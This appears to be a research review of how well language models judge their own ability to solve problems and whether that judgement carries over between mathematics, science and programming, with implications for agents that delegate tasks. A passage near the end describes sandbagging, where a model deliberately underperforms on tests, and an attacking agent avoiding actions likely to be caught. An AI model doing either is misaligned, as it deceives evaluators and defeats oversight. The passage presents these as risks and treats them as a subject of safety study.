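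*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tested how 17 models made choices about individual questions in a "Delegate Game". Each model first saw how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, it then chose whether to answer or let the teammate answer, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. The model never had to state its confidence.

Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in a separate test. With surface signs of difficulty controlled for, the strongest partial correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.5, and they varied between question sets. Models relied heavily on the surface signs, sometimes instead of any internal signal. More recent models did better, so the limits Ackerman found may not apply to the newest models.

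Human difficulty is also easier to learn than the model's own success. Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict how hard a problem is for humans from a model's activations much more accurately than they could predict whether the model would solve it. Much of the information about human difficulty is in the problem's wording. A predictor that used only word frequencies reached a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success. A model that learns whichever signal is easiest would probably learn human difficulty first.

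Part of the gap between the two signals comes from noise. The researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem, which limits how well anything can predict it. But they used 50 attempts for the Qwen models, and the activations still correlated with those models' success at only 0.64, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for human difficulty.

The same study also has evidence that models represent more than how difficult a problem is for humans. At all three reasoning levels, the predictor trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

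Yang and colleagues' comparison with OLMoE is the best evidence against the difficulty explanation. The decisions of their trained models followed those models' own success rates more closely than OLMoE's. The researchers also compared the trained models with a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing those OLMoE was least likely to solve. The trained models' Macro-F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 higher, although they were given only the text of each problem and the rule used 32 attempts by OLMoE.

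These models had trained on mathematics or science, but the test problems were all in programming. Some of what the models had learned about themselves therefore carried over to a new subject, which is hard to explain if they had learned only the surface signs of difficult mathematics or science.

OLMoE is only one comparison, though, and it comes from a different laboratory, so the decisions could still reflect what is hard for Qwen models in general. Yang and colleagues tested this partly by swapping policies between Qwen models. A policy trained for Qwen3-8B kept a share of mathematics problems 11 percentage points higher than the share Qwen3-1.7B could solve, while the policy trained for Qwen3-1.7B matched that share almost exactly. The policies for the 4B and 8B models kept almost the same share of problems, but those two models also solve almost the same share, so comparing them isn't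 informative. The researchers compared only overall rates, which don't show whether each policy chose the right problems for its own model.

Xiao and colleagues found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, given the same kind of training to predict Llama3-70B's success, was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well. Because neither model clearly beat that baseline, the comparison is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

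### Missing facts and long derivations

Comparisons between models can also hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether each of three models would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's activations for the same question. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe using another model's activations could therefore do well just by predicting whether that other model would succeed.

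The researchers then scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a small advantage of about 5%, consistent across all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics, another model's activations did as well or better.

This suggests that models fail in different ways in the two subjects. A model may retrieve a fact, or fail to, while it is still reading the question. In line with this, the advantage on factual questions first appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones. A mistake in a derivation happens in a step the model hasn't yet written when it reads the problem. The model may be able to estimate from the problem how long and difficult the derivation will be, but another capable model can estimate that too.

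If this is right, a judgement learned from calculations should transfer better to physics problems that need calculation than to biology questions that need recall. Yang and colleagues' science test set has 229 physics, 200 chemistry, 144 health and 127 biology questions, but their transfer results combine all four. Scoring each subject separately would be an easy first test of this prediction.

The evidence so far doesn't fit this explanation well. The Delegate Game showed no advantage for factual questions over reasoning questions. Wu and colleagues' training on mathematics improved discrimination on SimpleQA, which is almost pure recall, while Lee and Lee's training barely improved it on GPQA, where many questions need reasoning. These two results are the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although the studies used different models and both measured confidence after the model had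 answered.

Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations have no advantage over another model's in predicting its success in mathematics, though both may still be predictive. Their main tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same overall pattern. They also tested fixed activations, whereas Yang and colleagues changed the models' weights, which may be why they found model-specific judgement on programming problems.

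### Confidence in familiar problems

A model may also judge a problem solvable because it has seen similar ones. Its judgement would then be reliable only on familiar problems, even within one subject. A judgement trained on public mathematics benchmarks would be especially likely to have this weakness.

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) looked for this effect in science, technology, engineering and medicine. They asked each of four models to write 34 problems per field that it was confident it could solve, and then to confirm that it could. They made three altered versions of each problem by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The model then had to solve each altered version or declare it infeasible.

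The table shows the share of altered versions that each model declared infeasible:

| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Every model reversed its judgement on more than 45% of the altered problems. Kale and Nadadur say the effect is strongest in science and medicine, and suggest that standard jargon and textbook problems encourage memorisation in those fields. Science does stand out, with an average of 0.84, but medicine averages 0.61, the same as technology, and no model had its highest value in medicine.

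The experiment doesn't establish that memorisation is the cause. Changing the numbers in a problem by 15% can make its data inconsistent, in which case "infeasible" is the right response. The researchers refined their process by checking 10% of the altered problems by hand, but they don't report how often the models could solve the original or altered versions. If a model could solve an altered problem, calling it infeasible was underconfident, and the model's confidence in the original may have been justified.

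Some of the results are also inconsistent. Kale and Nadadur report how often two versions of the same problem, including the original, got different judgements. Mistral Large accepted its original science problems and rejected 96% of the altered ones, so by the study's formula at least 48% of pairs should have got different judgements, but the reported figure is 34%.

The study shows that a model's judgement can depend heavily on how a problem is presented. It can't explain differences between mathematics and science, because it didn't include mathematics.

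Yang and colleagues' programming test is some evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Its medium and hard problems came from contests held after the models' reported training cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The models trained on mathematics or science attempted 32% to 80% of the medium problems but only 11% to 33% of the hard ones, and each model's rate on the hard problems was less than half its rate on the medium ones. Untrained models attempted nearly all of both. The trained models also attempted 95% to 99% of the easy problems, but most of those came from older public sets that the models may have seen.

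### Differences in measurement

A judgement may seem to fail in a new subject because the tests measure different things. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the Delegate Game, eight of 11 models improved their accuracy through delegation on GPQA's multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did on SimpleQA's short-answer factual questions. This could mean that models judge their reasoning better than their knowledge, or just that multiple-choice questions are easier to judge.

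To isolate the effect of format, the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of the factual questions. Several models that had failed on the original factual questions succeeded on the multiple-choice version, while success on GPQA's reasoning questions became much less common in the short-answer version. Most of the difference between the original tests therefore seemed to come from the format.

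The improvement in accuracy also depends on how often a model delegates and on whether its answers change between the separate test and the game. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between a model's choice to answer and its success in the separate test. Most models had a significant correlation on all four sets of questions, and the sets differed less than they did in accuracy improvement. The highest correlation was only 0.32, before controlling for surface signs of difficulty.

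Yang and colleagues label mathematics and science questions by different rules, which could also make a judgement learned in one subject fail in the other. The mathematics rule requires only one correct attempt in five, so self-solve becomes the more likely label once a model's chance of success on one attempt passes about 13%. Under the stricter science rule, the chance has to pass 50%. A model that had learned the mathematics rule perfectly would therefore try to solve science questions on which its chance was between 13% and 50%, most of which are labelled delegate. It could pass 13% just by ruling out three of ten answer options and guessing among the rest. Labelled science questions could correct this misplaced cutoff.

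Within mathematics, however, the choice of rule made little difference, even when Yang and colleagues scored models trained under different rules on the same measure, success on a single attempt. Most of these problems may be either easy or nearly impossible for the models, so few fall in the range where the rules disagree. Science questions may fall in that range more often.

The share of solvable problems could also matter, since a model may go on delegating at the rate it learned in mathematics. The scores for always self-solving imply that OLMo2-7B can solve about 64% of the mathematics problems and 28% of the science questions, so if it delegated at the old rate, it would keep more than twice as many science questions as it can solve. But for Qwen3-4B the shares are about 75% and 70%, a difference too small to explain why its judgement carried over poorly to science.

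### Why transfer may work better in one direction

Yang and colleagues tested transfer both from mathematics to science and from science to mathematics. Judgement learned in science scored higher when tested in mathematics than judgement learned in mathematics did when tested in science. But scores were also lower in science when training and testing were in the same subject. Compared with training in the tested subject, training in the other subject lowered Macro-F1 by more than 0.04 only for Qwen3-4B, which lost 0.13 when tested in science. The asymmetry therefore comes largely from that one result.

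The mathematics test may also be easier to do well on. A policy trained on science could score well there by delegating the AIME problems and keeping the grade-school ones, but it can't sort the science questions by source because they all come from one exam set. Yang and colleagues used a shuffling test to measure how much this sorting contributes to the scores of policies trained on mathematics. Running the same test on the policies trained on science would show whether they can also distinguish between problems from the same source.

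Other research does not suggest that self-assessment learned in science generally transfers better than self-assessment learned in mathematics. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, confidence transferred better from GSM8K to MMLU-Pro than in the other direction.

A similar asymmetry exists in problem-solving skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, a different group from the one that studied self-assessment, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy gained on MATH500 and GPQA:

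| Trained on | Gain in mathematics (MATH500) | Gain in science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 |

Training on science helped mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics helped science less than training on any other subject did. Training on mathematics and then science gave 83% accuracy in mathematics and 41% in science, while the reverse order gave 78% and 25%. The researchers suggest that the model saw more mathematics than science in its original training, so almost any later training can bring out its mathematical skill.

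Some of these gains may have come from the model learning to answer in the required form rather than from better reasoning. Its accuracy on GPQA was 8% to 11% at the start and 20% after training on mathematics. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

The two asymmetries may be related, since both appear in Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and run in the same direction. If a model already has a rich representation of its mathematical ability, training in any subject might teach it to use that representation, while judging itself in science might require training in science. This is conjecture, and none of these studies tested it. Training Qwen3-4B to assess itself left its accuracy almost unchanged, so a transfer of skill can't directly explain the transfer of judgement, though the two could share a cause.

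### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would vary one thing at a time, using four groups of problems: mathematics that needs calculation, mathematics that needs recall (such as stating a theorem), science that needs calculation, and science that needs recall. Each problem would have a short-answer and a multiple-choice version, and each group would include newly written problems and checked rewordings of old ones. The researchers would measure success rates using the same number of attempts on every problem, and select problems so that the distribution of these rates was similar in every group.

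They would then train a model on one group at a time to give a probability of success before answering, and test it on all four groups. They would report AUROC, as well as Macro-F1 before and after resetting the cutoff with a few labelled problems from the new group. A second model of similar ability, preferably from the same family, would also attempt every problem, so that the researchers could separately analyse the problems only one of the two can solve.

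The explanations predict different results for a model trained on mathematical calculation:

| Main cause of failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model learned signs of difficulty | Its judgement predicts the second model's success about as well as its own |
| Failures differ in kind | Its judgement carries over to calculation in science but not to recall, even within mathematics |
| Familiarity from memorised problems | Its judgement works on old problems and gets worse on new or reworded ones in every group |
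| Differences in measurement | Its judgement carries over well to every group once format, labels and success rates match |

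## What this means for agents that rely on self-assessment

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a search engine. Its judgement of its own ability can affect whether it accepts a task, passes a problem to a stronger model, asks a person for help, or gives up on an attempt that is going badly. A misjudgement has different consequences for each of these decisions. An agent may also move from one subject to another without anyone checking that its judgement is still accurate.

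### Accepting work when failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench in one attempt. They warned the models that a failure after a confident prediction would have severe consequences. In a separate run, each model attempted every task.

Despite the warning, every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as general capability increased and AUROC seemed to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

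The researchers then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each one, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Its earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, so it could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences, in which half the contracts were solvable.

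If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2.

A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, even if it accurately ranks the contracts by how likely it is to solve them. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns $0.20 per contract, and one that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others would earn $0.50.

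By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of them, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more profit, with only slight gains in AUROC. Past failures therefore helped these models mostly by leading them to accept fewer contracts. They already had some idea of which contracts were risky, but at first they accepted too many to benefit from it.

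Experience didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking contracts. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, with average predictions above 50% even after they had seen about half their attempts fail.

The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities. At a given level of accumulated profit, a single probability cutoff explained nearly all of a model's choices. When gains and losses were equal, a model maximising expected profit would accept any task it rated above 50%, but these models required a higher probability. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. The models may instead have been partly correcting for their own inflated estimates. If tasks rated at 80% succeed only half the time, requiring a stated 80% is sensible.

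The test was easier than real work in two ways. The prompt told models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore profit by recognising which tasks are hard for every model, without assessing its own ability. The test left out tasks that only some models can solve, where self-assessment would matter most.

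### Losing track during a long task

An agent working on a long task can revise its judgement as it goes. To test this, Barkan and colleagues gave five OpenAI models and five Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in real software repositories. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times, and after each use it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

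All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected the models' estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps, then fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the two groups became harder to tell apart. This is a problem for an agent that has to decide when to stop, because the longer a failing attempt goes on, the less its stated confidence indicates that it will fail. Several Sonnet models did improve significantly when asked to reflect on their submitted work. Most of the OpenAI models improved during the task itself.

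These results may not hold for current agents. The newest models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people use its models, including the coding agent Claude Code. People had some form of oversight of 87% of tool uses in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but of only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Experienced users tended to let Claude Code work alone and step in when something went wrong.

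On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. One would hope to see this in an agent that recognises its limits, but the figures don't show whether it asked about the tasks it would otherwise have failed. Some questions may have been about unclear instructions rather than its own ability. The figures also come mostly from software development, so they are limited evidence about agents working in science.

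### Passing problems to a stronger model

Yang and colleagues tested whether self-assessment improves results when a small model can call a larger one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with RLVR on mathematics, and let them pass problems to Qwen3-235B-A22B. The table shows the share of 490 mathematics problems answered correctly:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | 0.60 | 0.69 |
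| Untrained model decides | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random delegation, same number of calls as the trained model | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained model decides | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model answers everything | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Calls made by the trained model | 96 | 73 |

Qwen3-4B gained about 52 correct answers from 73 calls to the large model, whereas 73 random calls would have gained about 12. It closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to the large model while delegating only 15% of the problems. Deciding whether to delegate took an average of only 0.39 seconds per problem.

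This is good evidence that self-assessment can be useful within its training subject, but not that it transfers, because the policies were both trained and tested on mathematics. Random delegation also doesn't control for any gain from recognising AIME problems. A better comparison would be a rule that delegates AIME problems first, using the same number of calls.

In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B on 700 science questions. The small model failed on 49.1% of the questions. The larger model could correct it on 29.9% of all the questions, and both models failed on 19.2%. Even if the small model knew exactly which questions it would fail and passed only those on, the larger model would therefore get about two-fifths of them wrong.

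The researchers addressed this by changing the reward. Self-solving earned the small model's chance of success on the question, p_small. Delegating earned the larger model's chance, p_large, minus a charge λ for the call. The best policy is then to delegate only when

p_large − p_small > λ.

Policies trained this way did better than all the practical alternatives at similar delegation rates. But when the penalty for delegating was high, they learned never to delegate, partly because many training examples gave them no useful signal. They also trained on science, so this experiment doesn't test transfer between subjects either. The reward requires repeated attempts by both models, and the resulting judgement is specific to that pair, so it would need updating whenever someone replaced the larger model.

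### Knowing that help is needed, but not which kind

An agent may have several kinds of help to choose from. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, had GPT-OSS-120B work on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways. It made a direct attempt, corrected its own work, worked as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and deliberated as a group of agents. They also tested ways of choosing between these methods. The results for 423 held-out problems were:

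| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Model chooses a method from the problem | 73.8% | 71,300 |
| Self-correction if confidence is below 70% | 78.0% | 45,000 |
| First method to succeed, from cheapest to most expensive, chosen in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 |

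The confidence rule chose a method based on the chance of success the model stated before answering. It matched or beat the model's own choice of method while using far fewer tokens. But it was hardly better than always using self-correction, which solved 0.5 percentage points more problems with about 6% more tokens. So most of the rule's advantage over the model's own choices seems to come from self-correction being a good option, not from picking the right problems to use it on. The rule also used self-correction on the 94 of 423 problems where the model didn't give a usable confidence.

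In a separate test, the researchers asked the model for its confidence after a direct attempt and checked how well that confidence predicted different outcomes. They measured this with AUROC and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC summarises what share of the flagged problems have the outcome, and random guessing gets a score close to the outcome's overall frequency.

| Outcome | Frequency | AUROC | AUPRC |
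|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt fails | 0.434 | 0.885 | 0.895 |
| Some other method succeeds where it failed | 0.360 | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| Planner team succeeds after both cheaper methods fail | 0.088 | 0.726 | 0.167 |
| Only group deliberation succeeds | 0.042 | 0.764 | 0.104 |

The model was good at predicting failure, although the details it was shown, such as each problem's difficulty rating, may have helped. Its confidence was much less useful for choosing between the two methods that use the most tokens. The fall in AUPRC makes this look worse than it is, because AUPRC tends to be low for rare outcomes. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, fell less. Still, most of the problems flagged for one of these methods wouldn't have needed it, and each use takes hundreds of thousands of tokens.

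When asked directly which method to use, the model still chose one that used too few resources on 18% of problems and too many on 33%. Larger models from other families solved 80% to 83% of problems, but chose a method that used more resources than necessary on 63% to 71%.

The best method also varied when Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran two models on five tests, covering mathematics, engineering entrance exams, college science and two versions of a biology test. Group deliberation was best in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, but the planner team was 2.7 percentage points ahead for Gemma-4-31B in college science. An agent that moves from mathematics to science may therefore have to relearn both when it needs help and which kind of help to get.

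### Choosing among its own answers

Instead of asking for help, an agent can try a problem several times and pick the answer it judges best. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) tested this on 86 AIME problems with eight attempts each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. It therefore failed to pick an available correct answer on 11 problems.

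Majority voting didn't fix this. A stronger model from another family picked correct answers 3.5 percentage points more often, while a weaker one did so 2.3 points less often. With 86 problems, these are differences of three and two problems, so they are weak evidence about the value of an outside checker. Jain also concludes, from only two models, that the gap grows as models get better at producing answers.

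*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a broader study, supports using outside checkers. Models checked answers from other model families more effectively than their own answers or those from their own family. Checking generally helped less when the two models were more similar, perhaps because similar models make similar mistakes. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

If a model can't reliably recognise a correct answer among eight of its own, its approval of a single answer shouldn't be the only check on that answer.

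### A worked example of the costs

The value of self-assessment depends on the cost of errors. As an illustration, suppose a small model faces 100 science problems and can solve 70. A wrong answer costs 5 and a delegation costs 1. The small model's attempts are free, and the stronger solver is always right. The 37 delegations in the last three rows differ only in how well the model chooses them:

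| Policy | Unsolvable problems delegated | Solvable problems delegated | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always self-solve | 0 | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Always delegate | 30 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Good judgement | 22 | 15 | 8 | 77 |
| Weaker judgement | 17 | 20 | 13 | 102 |
| Random decisions | 11.1 | 25.9 | 18.9 | 131.5 |

The good policy has a total penalty of 77, with 37 from delegations and 40 from wrong answers. Delegating the same number of problems at random gives a penalty of 131.5, which is lower than never delegating but higher than delegating everything.

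The good policy has a Macro-F1 of 0.74, and the weaker one has 0.63. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained on science for Qwen3-4B scored 0.64 in science, so a policy of that quality could cost about as much as delegating everything, even though it is clearly better than chance. The version trained on mathematics scored only 0.51 in science, which is close to random.

The best policy depends on the penalties. If a wrong answer carried a penalty of 2, a model with the weaker judgement would do slightly better by always self-solving, for a total penalty of 60, than by following its judgement, for a total of 63. Good judgement would still give the lowest total, 53.

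These costs also depend on the assumption that the stronger solver is always right. It might also fail on 12 of the 30 problems the small model can't solve, close to the proportion in Yang and colleagues' science experiment. If so, and if a wrong answer costs 5, always delegating would cost 160, more than always self-solving. The good policy would cost about 121 if the 22 of those 30 problems that it delegates include a proportional share of the 12 failures.

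The best cutoff also depends on the penalties for answering wrongly and for delegating. If the stronger solver is always right, the model should delegate when its expected penalty for answering, 5(1 − p), is more than 1, which means when its chance of success p is below 80%. A model trained to predict whether it will solve a problem in at least three of five attempts has learned a cutoff of around 50%, so it would keep many problems that it should delegate.

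### The case for and against relying on it

The main argument for self-assessment is that an agent has to make these choices somehow, and an agent that never assesses itself is in effect choosing to attempt everything. A short assessment takes little compute compared with a failed attempt, and the mathematics routing results show that it can save many calls to a larger model.

An agent can also combine its stated confidence with its record in each subject. In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) built a system of three GPT-4 agents with different instructions, one each for reasoning, retrieval and coding. Before an agent attempted a task, the system calculated a score by adding 60% of the agent's stated confidence to 40% of its past success rate on that type of task. If the score was too low, the other agents assessed the task and the most confident one took it. After each task, the system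 moved the agent's success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

The system answered 82.4% of 700 tasks correctly, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote of all three agents and 73.7% for AutoGen, an existing multi-agent framework. Accuracy fell to 75.6% when a fixed confidence replaced self-assessment, to 78.1% without the stated confidence, and to 79.2% when the success rates stayed fixed.

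Tracking success rates separately for each subject is a sensible way to avoid relying on transfer, but Wang and Shu's test favoured the system. They used their own benchmark, with tasks written by GPT-4, and the system updated its success rates using the correct answers or a GPT-4 judge. A deployed agent often has neither. The reported number of model calls, 1,382, also seems too low, since assessing and attempting each of 700 tasks in separate calls would take at least 1,400. Calibration error was higher on hard tasks (0.132) than on easy ones (0.051).

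Self-assessment can also help a model choose what to learn next. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to assess itself on MMLU-Pro, then used it to select medical exam questions that it was inclined to delegate, leaving out those that seemed unusually easy or hard. Training on 2,500 selected questions gave 57% accuracy, compared with 48% after training on all 50,000 and 43% after training on a random 2,500. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B. Choosing a poor training question only wastes some training, which is less harmful than giving someone a wrong answer after a poor decision to self-solve.

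The case against relying on self-assessment is strongest when an agent's confidence is the only safeguard against a serious mistake. Overconfidence can grow during a task, and a change of subject can make the agent's judgement less accurate without any visible sign. Outside checks, such as software tests or formal proofs, are usually safer where they exist. Many science questions have no check that is as easy to run, so an agent may depend most on self-assessment in a subject where it works less well.

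Better self-assessment would make agents more reliable, but it could also help a model that is working against its overseers. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. A model that wants to score 50% might try to answer half of the questions correctly and get the rest wrong on purpose. If it can solve only 70% of the questions it tries, it will score 35%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets by enough for people to notice. Similarly, an agent carrying out a cyberattack is harder to catch if it can tell which actions will fail and avoid them.

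### What to do in practice

Developers should measure self-assessment in every subject where an agent will use it. This requires questions with known answers and several attempts at each. Yang and colleagues' science test has 700 questions, so five attempts at each would mean generating and checking 3,500 solutions. Developers should also report how much the agent's decisions cost at realistic prices, compared with the cost of always solving the problem itself, always delegating, and delegating at random at the same rate.

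If the agent still ranks problems well in the new subject, a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to reset its cutoff. Yang and colleagues used 500 questions per model and subject to set cutoffs for untrained confidence signals. At five attempts per question, that takes 2,500 solutions. The agent also has to provide a score, such as the probability it gives to "delegate", because a decision alone has no cutoff to adjust. If the agent no longer ranks problems well, it needs either training in the new subject or a different signal.

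Developers also need to repeat the measurement after any further training. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on bare decisions in science, its score against the original labels kept rising even as its score against fresh labels fell. Its accuracy collapsed after the first pass through the data. RLVR was much safer, changing 4.5% of the labels on average across eight mathematics and coding tests, no more than noise alone would. A full check requires repeating all the attempts, but a smaller sample should reveal a collapse in accuracy.

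Where pre-answer judgement is weak, agreement among several sampled answers may work better. This table compares the Macro-F1 of agreement among an untrained model's answers with that of the RLVR-trained judgement:

| Model and subject | Trained judgement | Agreement, 3 answers | Agreement, 5 answers | Agreement, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
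| OLMo2-7B, science | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2-7B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

In science, agreement between repeated answers was a better predictor of success than the trained judgement for both models, and three answers were enough for Qwen3-4B. In mathematics, the trained judgement was better, and the model didn't have to generate any solutions first. The comparison favours agreement, because the labels also came from repeated attempts.

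The extra attempts can easily cancel out the savings. In the worked example, good judgement has about the same Macro-F1 as agreement between attempts has in science, and it saves the cost of 23 delegations compared with delegating everything. Five attempts at each of 100 problems means 500 solutions, so agreement is worthwhile only if each solution costs less than about a twentieth of a delegation. With three attempts, the limit is about a thirteenth. A small local model paired with an expensive remote one may meet these limits.

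Jain's result on majority voting is a reason for caution about using agreement between attempts to decide when to delegate, but it doesn't rule this out. Voting fails when most attempts are wrong, but if those attempts also disagree with each other, the disagreement is still a good reason to delegate. The danger is that a model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer and so look reliable. Developers can estimate how often this happens in each subject by counting errors among the questions on which all of the model's answers agree.
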